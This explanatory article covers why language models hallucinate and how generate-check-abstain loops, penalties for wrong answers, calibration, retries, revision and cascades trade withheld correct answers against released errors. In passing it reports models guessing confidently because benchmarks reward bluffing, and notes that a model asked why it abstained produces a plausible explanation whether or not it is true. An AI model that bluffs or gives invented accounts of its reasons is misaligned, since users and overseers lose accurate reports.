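# Generate, check, abstain: language models that withhold answers they cannot verify

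## Why language models guess, and how declining to answer is measured

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage with likely next words. It often answers a question even when its training has not equipped it to get the answer right. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

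The better reply to the birthday question would have been "I don't know". That reply is an abstention, which means declining to answer because the answer is not known or nobody can verify it. Refusing a harmful request is different. A model that will not explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the answer, but withholds it because of what the user might do with it.

A generate-check-abstain loop produces abstentions by design. The model first writes a candidate answer, which the user does not yet see. A checker then tests or scores it. The checker may be the same model, another model, a search, a test suite or a proof checker. If the candidate passes, the user receives it; otherwise the user receives "I don't know". Because checkers make mistakes, some wrong answers reach the user (released errors) and some right ones do not (withheld correct answers). Two pass rates describe a checker's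 accuracy: s is the share of right candidates it passes, and f is the share of wrong ones it passes. A perfect checker has s = 1 and f = 0. A checker that passes everything has s = f = 1, which is equivalent to having no checker.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and withhold answers with low confidence scores, which is called selective answering. Or they can train the model to decide when to say "I don't know", which is called abstention training.

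### Where the guesses come from

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace guessing to two stages of a model's making. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus. Their argument compares two tasks: writing a valid statement, and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second job after a fashion. Take the probability it assigns to the statement, and call the statement valid if that probability clears a cut-off. A model that judges badly in this way must also write badly, and the paper proves a bound:

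error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the judging test is half valid statements and half random false ones. The symbols |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model could plausibly write. For birthdays the ratio |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures how much the model and the training text differ in the total probability they give to statements above the cut-off. Training on next-word prediction pushes δ towards zero, so it does little to lower the minimum error rate.

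A model can learn spelling from more text because spelling follows rules, but it can't learn to judge answers about facts that follow no pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares this to sorting pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but it can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph. For such facts, the bound is simpler. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

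The reasoning that links the rate to facts the model *has* seen goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of seeing something new from the share of things seen only once so far. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appeared only once, then about a fifth of the next ones drawn will be new to the sample. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

This theorem is about idealised base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, and assumes error-free training text and facts assigned at random. It does not make hallucination inevitable, because a program with a fixed table of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. Missing facts are also only one source of error. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, in ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way the model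 represents text, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

The birthday case shows that a model can represent its uncertainty and still give a false answer. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. That is the best it can do as a predictor of text, but when it writes a single date, that date will be false 364 times out of 365, and the reader won't see the probabilities behind it.

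Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know. The second half of the argument explains why this has only partly happened. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. A randomly guessed birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, like a wrong answer. So some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, however unlikely it is to be right, just as it does for a student taking an exam that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers.

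Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know":

- GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, which score multiple-choice accuracy
- BIG-Bench Hard, which uses multiple choice or exact matching
- Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH, which compare the final answer with a reference
- IFEval, which checks whether a text follows its instructions
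- SWE-bench, which runs tests on repairs to software
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions

The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. A reply that does not meaningfully help the user earns 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors earns 5 or 6, so bluffing may still score higher than declining to answer. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and the researchers picked those that leaderboards display prominently. The wider HELM collection at Stanford, for instance, includes a bias test on which "can't be known" is often the correct answer. But developers compete on the headline scores, so this is the right sample for an argument about incentives.

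*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, shows the effect in two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% right, but it got 76.8% wrong and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%.

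GPT-5-mini seems to have known the answers to few of the questions it declined. When the researchers told it to make its best guess, it answered nearly everything. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and wrong ones by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

The same paper also reports testing a simple remedy on four leading models, which was to ask each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but right answers also fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

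It is harder to say how much of today's guessing comes from scoreboards. The bound for pretraining is proved, given its assumptions. The second half of the argument describes how an industry behaves, and nobody has tested it by training the same model under two scoring regimes across the whole field. The pressure to guess is real, but developers can evidently resist it, since GPT-5-mini learned to abstain on most of SimpleQA while the leaderboards stayed the same.

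### When an answer is worth giving

The obvious repair is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is the penalty. If the candidate has probability p of being right, then releasing it earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays when p(1 + λ) > λ, that is, when p exceeds the threshold

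t = λ/(1 + λ)

With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and every guess is worth making, as in accuracy scoring. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 as the penalty for 75%; its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3.) Several exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Evaluators can also state the penalty in the prompt so that a model can adapt.

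Under this rule with λ = 1, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and its o4-mini scores −56.2. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero, higher than both. The o4-mini model ranks above GPT-5-mini only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twelfth of the credit for a right one.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked on machines that read printed characters off cheques, and described the best possible reader in a 1957 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine could either identify a character or reject it. Each misreading carried its own penalty, since taking a four for a nine may do more harm than taking it for an asterisk. The penalty had to be higher for a misreading than for a rejection, and higher for a rejection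 than for a correct reading. The optimal machine picks the decision with the lowest expected penalty. When all misreadings are equally bad, Chow offered a second criterion, which is to fix the share of characters the machine may reject and minimise its errors.

Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and what is now called Chow's rule is usually written with costs instead of rewards. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states that if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs k, a model should answer only when the probability of being right exceeds 1 − k. This is equivalent to the payoff rule. Compared with a right answer, abstaining loses 1 and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. Dividing both by 1 + λ gives an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of k = 1/(1 + λ), so 1 − k equals λ/(1 + λ). For example, a rejection cost of 0.2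 corresponds to a penalty of 4, and both give a threshold of 80%. The same paper points out that the rule does not require the exact probability. With an 80% threshold, the model answers whether a candidate's probability of being right is 88% or 96%.

### Coverage and risk

Often nobody can say how heavily to penalize an unnecessary refusal to answer relative to a wrong answer. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to weigh a needless handover against a crash. They avoid setting a penalty by reporting two quantities instead. Coverage, c, is the share of questions that get an answer, and risk, r, is the share of those answers that are wrong.

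A system with a confidence score can trade coverage for lower risk. It answers only when the score clears a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces coverage, and it also reduces risk if the score is good. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two ways to choose a point on the curve. One is to cap risk and maximize coverage, and the other is to set a minimum coverage and minimize risk.

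Geifman and El-Yaniv's results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, show what such a curve looks like. Their network erred on about 6.5% of all images. When it answered for 96% of them, the risk was 4.9%, and at 79% coverage it was 0.9%. Out of 10,000 images, 96% coverage withholds roughly 400 answers, about 180 of them wrong and 220 right. Coverage of 79% withholds about 2,140, some 570 of them wrong and 1,570 right. The number of right answers withheld per error avoided therefore rises as coverage falls, from an average of little more than one at 96% coverage to nearly three at 79%.

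Neither the share of questions a model answers nor its accuracy on those answers is very informative alone. Given 10,000 questions, one model might answer 5% of them with 99% accuracy, while another answers 80% with 90% accuracy.

| | Cautious model | Forthcoming model |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% |
| Risk | 1% | 10% |
| Right answers | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Abstentions | 9,500 | 2,000 |
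| Score at λ = 1 | 490 | 6,400 |
| Score at λ = 9 | 450 | 0 |

The cautious model has a tenth of the other model's risk, but the other model gives almost fifteen times as many right answers. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 8.4 per false answer, so the cautious model is the better choice only when one false answer does more harm than about eight right answers do good.

Even this comparison may be unfair to the model that answers more questions. If its threshold were raised until it also answered only 5% of the questions, its risk might drop below 1%, or it might hardly change. We can't tell from the table, because it includes only one point from each curve. This is why researchers compare methods at matched coverage, with both answering the same share of questions.

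An average risk can also hide a group of answers that the model should have withheld. The forthcoming model's 8,000 answers could consist of 7,000 at 98% accuracy and 1,000 at 34%. At a penalty of 1, those 1,000 answers would lose 320 points in total, but the overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show this loss.

### Calibration and ranking

Everything so far leans on a confidence score, and such a score can be good in two separate ways.

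Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days. Ranking ability is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A random score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1.

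Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. One scorer gives every answer a 60% probability of being right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and it is useless as a filter, because any threshold releases all the answers or none. A second scorer gives the right answers 97% and the wrong ones 93%. Its probabilities are badly calibrated, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 95% releases only the 60 right answers.

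Someone still has to find that 95% threshold. With a penalty of 3, the payoff rule sets the threshold at 75%. If the second scorer's scores are read as probabilities, it releases all 100 answers, for a total of 60 − 120 = −60. The first scorer releases none and gets 0. A scorer's ranking of the answers determines how good the filter could be, and its calibration determines whether the formula gives the right threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv needed only a ranking because they set the threshold on images whose correct labels they already had.

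*Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Chow's result that the best score for a classifier with a fixed list of labels and calibrated probabilities is the probability of the top label. Free text has no such list. The same fact can be worded in many ways, and there is no finite set of sentences over which to make the probabilities sum to 1. A language model therefore needs another source for its score.

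A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and assigns 0% confidence to every answer has a calibration error of zero.

A model can also abstain at about the right overall rate but on the wrong problems. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or pass it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learned to do this from a stronger model's written explanations. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. If it had attempted every problem, 81.8% of its decisions would have been right. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, reached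 87.8%.

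## How the loop works and what retries do to it

A few lines of pseudocode describe the whole loop:

```
answer(question, max_tries):
    repeat up to max_tries times:
        candidate = generate(question)
        verdict = check(question, candidate)
        if verdict is PASS:       return candidate
        if verdict is NO RESULT:  return "I couldn't check my answer"
    return "I don't know"
```

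The generate step takes the question and any documents the system has fetched, and produces a candidate answer. The check step takes the question and the candidate, and returns a verdict. Some checkers produce a score, which the system converts to a pass or fail using a threshold. Setting `max_tries` to 1 runs the loop without retries.

The check step is usually better without the conversation that produced the candidate. *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems in mathematics, uses separate agents for proving and verifying because sharing a context led to circular reasoning on research-level proofs.

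The NO RESULT branch is there because checks sometimes break. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Viva La Vida*, traced three runs of a system that searched for proofs without a proof checker. Three language models had to approve a proof unanimously, and the system counted a crash or an unreadable reply as a failure to approve. In 10 of 12 verification events, one of the three crashed or gave an unreadable reply, so no proof could have passed, however good it was. The system raised no error. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694.

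### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. The checker passes 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones, so s = 0.9 and f = 0.2. With a single try per question, this happens:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 600 | 400 |
| Released | 540 | 80 |
| Withheld | 60 | 320 |

Coverage is 62%. Risk falls from 40% to 80/620, or 12.9%, and the price is 60 withheld correct answers.

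Whether the loop does better than answering everything depends on the penalty λ for a wrong answer. Answering everything scores 600 − 400λ, and the loop scores 540 − 80λ. The loop scores higher when λ exceeds 60/320, or about 0.19. At that threshold, a wrong answer does about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

The loop lowers the score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, where λ is 0. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports this result for a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt at each. Using a language model to judge and filter its patches cut this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt.

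There is an upper limit too. Once λ passes 540/80, or 6.75, the loop scores less than zero and the system would do better to answer nothing. The same number comes out of a short formula:

odds of being right after passing = odds before the check × s/f

Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The ratio s/f is 4.5, so the odds for an answer that passes the check are 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75. The payoff rule from the previous section, stated in odds, is to release an answer when its odds of being right exceed λ.

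By the same formula, risk rises when the questions get harder, even if the checker stays the same. If the model gets only 200 of the 1,000 questions right, the checker passes 180 right candidates and 160 wrong ones, so risk is 47%. The check raises the odds that a candidate is right from 0.25 to only 1.125. To bring risk back down to 12.9%, s/f would have to be 27. With s at 0.9, the checker would have to pass about 3% of wrong candidates instead of 20%.

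The risk therefore depends as much on how often the model is right to begin with as on the checker's pass rates. Those rates are more or less properties of the checker, though a later example complicates this. A developer who tests the loop on easy questions and attributes the 12.9% to the checker alone will underestimate the risk on harder questions.

### Retries when every attempt is a fresh draw

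The loop in the first example returns "I don't know" for 380 questions. Retrying them is a natural next step, and the effect of a retry depends on why the first attempt failed.

Start with the kindest assumption, that every attempt at every question is independently right 60% of the time. One attempt can then end in three ways:

- It releases a right answer, with probability a = 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.
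- It releases a wrong answer, with probability b = 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.
- It fails the check, with probability 1 − a − b = 0.38.

The loop goes on to another attempt only after a failure, so after N tries a question is still unanswered with probability 0.38^N. Each try that does release something releases the same mix of right and wrong answers. Hence

coverage = 1 − (1 − a − b)^N

risk = b/(a + b)

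With three tries, coverage rises from 62% to about 94.5% and risk stays at 12.9%. Out of 1,000 questions, the loop releases 823 right answers and 122 wrong ones, and leaves 55 unanswered. The numbers of right and wrong answers both rise by about half.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove the result for a loop with no limit on tries. It releases a wrong answer with probability b/(a + b) and needs 1/(a + b) attempts on average, which is 1.6 here. For a loop limited to N tries, Iyengar derives the chance of releasing a right answer as a/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)^N). As N grows, this approaches a ceiling of a/(a + b), or 87.1%, which only a better model or checker can raise.

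A stricter check raises the ceiling but lowers coverage, which retries can then restore. Suppose a candidate must pass two checks whose errors are independent. Then a = 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.486 and b = 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016, so risk drops to 3.2%. A single try covers 50% of questions, and three tries cover 88%. Iyengar's planning method, which picks settings using a small labelled sample, also paired stricter checks with more retries for the coding agent. It used no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

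Long tasks need the extra strictness because errors add up when each step builds on the one before. Zhao and colleagues give the chance that a chain of n steps goes wrong somewhere as 1 − (1 − q)^n, where q is the risk of error at each step. A 16-step chain fails 89% of the time when q is 12.9%, and about 40% of the time when q is 3.2%.

Extra checks help less when the judges' errors are not independent. Iyengar studied eight language models that had judged answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A randomly chosen judge passed 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls passed 95.5% and 53.4%, so the eight extra calls barely helped. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine calls to choose among 64 candidates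 raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. It took a sample of labelled answers to tell which case applied.

### Retries when some questions are out of reach

Under the opposite assumption, the model always gets the same 600 questions right and the other 400 wrong, and the checker's errors are independent from one check to the next. The 380 questions that go to a second try then include 60 that the model can answer and 320 that it can't.

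| Try | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Risk on this try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 80 | 12.9% |
| 2 | 54 | 64 | 54.2% |
| 3 | 5.4 | 51.2 | 90.5% |
| All three | 599.4 | 195.2 | 24.6% |

Three tries nearly double the risk. They have the same effect as a single try with a laxer checker that passes 99.9% of right candidates and 48.8% of wrong ones. With enough tries every wrong answer gets through, and risk rises to 40%, the same as with no checker. By the payoff rule, the second try is worth making only if λ is below 54/64, or 0.84, and the third only if it is below about 0.11.

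If the checker is also consistent, so that the same candidate always gets the same verdict, retries on these questions add cost without changing the outcome.

Real systems fall between the two assumptions, and there is good evidence that they are some way from the favorable one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves MATH problems in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

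Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how this affects the payoff. They drew 200 programs per task from each of several models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The benchmark's own unit tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. A correct program earned 1, a wrong program that passed the checker carried a penalty of between 0 and 8, and finding no passing program earned 0. The risk of accepting a wrong program rose with the number of tries, because easy tasks dropped out within a few attempts and passing programs were more likely to be wrong on the tasks that remained.

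With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the experiment did not penalize computing time. At high enough penalties, the best number of tries was zero. The rise was steep for Llama-3.1-70B and gentle for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not find an intuitive reason for the difference. All of these models are old, so the figure of five is of little use today, but the mechanism will apply to any model whose questions differ in difficulty.

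A late pass is therefore weaker evidence than an early one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the chance that a passing candidate is wrong, assuming the checker never rejects a right one. If one attempt in N passes, the formula works out to f(N − 1)/(1 − f), where f is the chance that the checker passes a wrong candidate. For the same checker with f at 2%, the chance that a passing candidate is wrong is 2% when one attempt in two passes, 18% when one in ten does, and 80% when one in forty does.

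Re-asking a model that has itself chosen to abstain shows a milder version of the same decline. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a small model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, so that it learned to say "I don't know". Whenever it did, they asked again, up to 64 times. Right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% of puzzles, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong or badly formatted answers rose from 3% to 7%. About 96% of the first round's answers were right, against about 79% of those that re-asking added. Re-asking therefore improves the overall score at the training penalty, but lowers it if the penalty exceeds about 3.75.

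Retries may also fail to recover right answers that the check rejected. Stroebl and colleagues considered wrongful rejections less of a problem than wrongful passes, because one can keep sampling until a right answer passes, but they noted that a checker might reject every right answer to a question. They did not know whether this happened in practice, but it does, at least when language models write the checkers. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well models write programs that judge whether an AI agent has done its task. Between 88% and 96% of each model's wrongful rejections came from programs that failed every candidate they checked, right or wrong, so more retries would not have helped.

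When attempts are limited, extra ones often help more on moderately hard questions than on the hardest. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, adding one attempt to k earlier ones raises the chance of ever solving it by p(1 − p)^k. A tenth attempt therefore adds 0.02 percentage points when p is 60%, 3.9 points when p is 10%, and 0.9 points when p is 1%. By then the model has almost certainly solved the easy question, and it will probably fail the hardest one again. Many systems still give the hardest questions the most attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) surveyed 221 papers on dividing up computing time and found at least 13 that do so.

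If the checker is lax, retrying a hopeless question can let a wrong answer through. When a checker passes 5% of wrong candidates, 16 tries at such a question will produce a wrongful pass more than half the time. In Bae's replays of stored attempts at hard problems, a 5% rate of wrongful passes removed nearly all the benefit of allocating attempts well, while a 20% rate of wrongful rejections did almost no harm. Allocating attempts well also requires knowing which questions are hopeless. Using records of how a related model had done on the same questions raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Without such records, no method beat taking the unsolved questions in turn. These results come from open models of modest size on mathematics, code and formal proofs. A new question from a user has no such record.

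So for most products the sensible limit on retries is low. A developer can find it by running the loop on questions with known answers and counting the right and wrong answers released on each try. The limit is the last try before the ratio of right to wrong answers first falls below λ.

### Revising the candidate

A retry throws the failed candidate away. A revision keeps it, and gives the model whatever the checker found wrong.

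Retrying works best when the checker can show what went wrong. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a team of agents that writes proofs for the proof checker Coq. When Coq rejects a proof, a fixer agent receives the error message and the part still to be proved, then revises and resubmits until Coq accepts the proof or the attempts run out. Aria proved all 4,257 of its target lemmas in about 16 days with no human help. A proof that Coq accepts is valid, so this loop can retry as often as its budget allows without raising the risk of returning an invalid proof.

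Revision loops that rely on language models as checkers have also done well on hard mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes two. A verify-and-refine pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google's Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems.

An early version for ordinary prose is EVER, by Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*. It checks each sentence before the model writes the next one, since an early falsehood tends to breed others. The steps are:

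1. The model writes a sentence.
2. It picks out the details that could be false, such as dates, places and jobs, and turns each into a yes-or-no question.
3. It answers each question "true", "false" or "not enough information", from memory or from search results.
4. It corrects details that the evidence contradicts. If the evidence doesn't settle a detail, it rewrites the whole sentence.
5. It checks the new sentence. If a detail still lacks support, the system abstains on a short question, or marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text.

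In the test, the models wrote short biographies, which were scored by the percentage of individual facts that a reference source supported. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 36.8 unaided, 46.7 when EVER checked its sentences from the model's own memory, and 76.9 when EVER could search the web. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the scores were 71.8, 75.2 and 94.5. Most of the gain came from the web search. These models are long out of date, but the reason for the gap still applies. A model that couldn't supply the right birthday when it wrote a sentence is unlikely to supply it when it checks the sentence.

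Revision can also do damage, by turning a right candidate into a wrong one. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives the break-even point for a system that replaces every flagged answer with its revision. Let R be the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, D the share of right answers that it spoils, and π the share of flagged answers that really are wrong. Revision gains πR and loses (1 − π)D, so it pays when

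π > D/(R + D)

In the running example the checker flags 380 candidates, of which 320 are wrong, so π is 84%. Suppose revision repairs 10% of the wrong ones and spoils 40% of the right ones. Revision breaks even when π is 80%, so here it helps, repairing 32 candidates and spoiling 24.

Despite that result, only 68 of the 380 revised candidates are right, so the loop can't release them without another check. A fresh check with the same pass rates as before would pass 61 right answers and 62 wrong ones. If the revision instead had good evidence to work from, repaired half of the wrong candidates and spoiled none of the right ones, the second check would pass 198 right answers and 32 wrong ones, about the same share of wrong answers as in the first batch. Revision is worth its extra calls when the checker supplies something new, such as an error message or a retrieved page. When the checker supplies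 only "try again", revision has the same leftovers problem as a retry. Hegde found this with an old and weak model, LLaMA-2-7B, on school mathematics. Revision repaired only 12% of wrong answers, and none of the policies tested improved accuracy significantly.

Choosing what to carry forward from a failed attempt also takes care. The proof-search system that Xu and colleagues traced kept a library of useful lemmas collected from proofs and their reviews. Of its 93 lemmas, 24 came from rejected arguments, and the library had dropped the part of the review that refuted them.

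### Keeping the part that passed

Long answers usually mix true and false claims, so withholding a whole answer because of one wrong date discards much that is correct. Suppose the example's checker tests each claim in a biography that makes 20 factual claims. Even if every claim is true, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.9^20, or 12%, so a loop that withheld any text with a failed claim would withhold 88% of fully correct biographies of this length. If 19 of the claims are true and one is false, removing only the claims that fail leaves an average of 17 true ones, with a 20% chance that the false one remains.

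Varshney, Yao and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2023), using articles on 150 topics. For each sentence, their system looked up the details the model had given low probability on the web, then had the model remove or replace whatever the search did not support. It detected about 88% of the hallucinations and fixed 57.6% of those. The share of hallucinated sentences fell from 47.5% to 14.5%. These repairs alone would remove only about half of the hallucinations, so much of the remaining drop presumably came from fixing errors before they spread to later sentences.

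When the detector mistakenly flagged a true statement, the repair introduced no new hallucinations. In Hegde's terms, D was zero, and in that case revising is worthwhile however imprecise the flags are.

Partial answers suit biographies, summaries and lists, where each claim stands by itself. They don't suit proofs or calculations, where a missing step invalidates the steps that depend on it. Omissions are also harder to notice than abstentions. A reader told "I don't know" can look elsewhere, but someone reading a list of a drug's side effects can't tell that the loop has deleted one. Marking the doubtful claim, as EVER does with "not sure", avoids the hidden gap but may leave a false claim in the answer.

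### Asking, or handing the question on

Sometimes the candidate fails because the question was unclear. "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one answer for the basketball player and another for the computer scientist, and a checker that finds both dates may well reject either one. Asking the user which person they mean takes one exchange and can resolve the ambiguity. Asking doesn't help when the missing piece is a fact the user doesn't know either, and people will soon tire of a system that asks before every answer.

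Passing the question to another model is called a cascade. A model that uses little compute answers what it can, and only the questions it fails on go to a model that uses more. This can save a lot of compute. Mohamadi and colleagues trained five versions of one small model with penalties of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 for wrong answers, and asked the most cautious version first. If it answered "I don't know", they asked the next most cautious, and so on. On hard problems from MATH, the cascade got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Asking the least cautious version 16 times and taking a majority vote got 91.1%.

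The last stage of that cascade was a poor one for anyone who minds errors:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four versions | 88.5% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| All five versions | 90.0% | 10.0% | about 0.1% |

The fifth version added about 1.4 percentage points of right answers and 3.1 of wrong ones, so it is worth including only if λ is below about 0.46. If the last member of a cascade always answers, the cascade never abstains, and the questions that reach that member are the worst ones to guess on.

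A stronger model should do better on the withheld questions than a bolder one. Suppose it gets half of the 380 withheld questions in the running example right. The same checker then passes 171 right answers and 38 wrong ones, a risk of 18%. However, the checker may pass a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers than of the weaker model's. On HumanEval problems, Iyengar found that the unit tests passed 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o, plausibly because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are subtler. If the checker passes 30% of the stronger model's wrong candidates instead of 20%, the 38 released errors become 57 and the risk on these questions rises to 25%. The developer therefore has to measure f again for each model in the cascade.

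Adding a second model of similar strength helps only to a limited extent, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Across the 128 MATH problems, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points to the share of problems solved, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. Stroebl and colleagues point out that retrying a weak model can't always match a strong one. If the strong model's accuracy on a single try is higher than the weak model's accuracy on answers that pass the checker, no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate.

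Handovers to a person are the most burdensome kind, and the loop's main job there is to save that person's time. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built at Google, where an agent writes patches for software bugs and engineers review them. On 174 human-reported bugs, a single attempt succeeded 11% of the time, so without filters a reviewer would have read about nine patches for every good one. The system added two filters. The first uses the bug report to skip bugs that the agent is unlikely to fix, before the agent starts. The second runs tests on the finished patch and has a language model judge it.

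| Filters in use | Bugs left | Chance that a patch is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Bug report only | 39 | 21% |
| Bug report, and a yes from the judge | 33 | 29% |
| Bug report, and top quarter of the judge's scores | 25 | 35% |
| Bug report, and top tenth of the judge's scores | 12 | 53% |

At the strictest setting, one of every two patches the reviewer reads is good. But the agent could fix about 47 of the 174 bugs given 20 attempts, and the filter on bug reports kept only about 17 of those. That loss may be acceptable when engineers' time is scarce and someone will fix the other bugs by hand anyway, but not if the agent is the only help available.

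The order of the filters also affects how much work they save. Skipping a bug before the agent starts avoids the whole repair attempt, whereas rejecting a finished patch avoids only the review. Using both filters worked better than using either alone, even though the patch judge also saw the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a finished patch tends to sway the judge toward accepting it, while a bug report alone does not have this effect.

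### Abstaining with a reason

If none of this is possible or worthwhile, the loop abstains, and its response can give the reason. Google's patch checker returns an explanation with its verdict. Unlike a bare "I don't know", a reason such as "I found two sources and they disagree" or "the search service is down, so I couldn't check this" helps the user decide whether to wait, rephrase or ask somebody else.

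Giving a reason for abstaining takes little extra work, but the reason is new text that may be false. A model asked why it abstained will produce a fluent explanation whether or not that was the cause. It is safer for the program around the model to build the reason from what it recorded: which check ran, what verdict it returned and how many attempts failed. The NO RESULT branch in the pseudocode does this for a broken check, and it would have shown the proof-search team on the first day that their verifier could not approve anything.

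## Checks that use only the model itself

The model that wrote a candidate answer can also check it without a search engine, test suite or second model, so a developer can apply this check to any question. It can work because a model's calculations contain more information than its answer. For example, a model asked for someone's birthday may spread its probability over 365 dates and write only one of them, but a program can still read the probabilities of the others.

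### The probability of the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a probability based on the question and the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, and programs usually add their logarithms instead:

summed score = log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + … + log p(token L)

mean score = summed score / L

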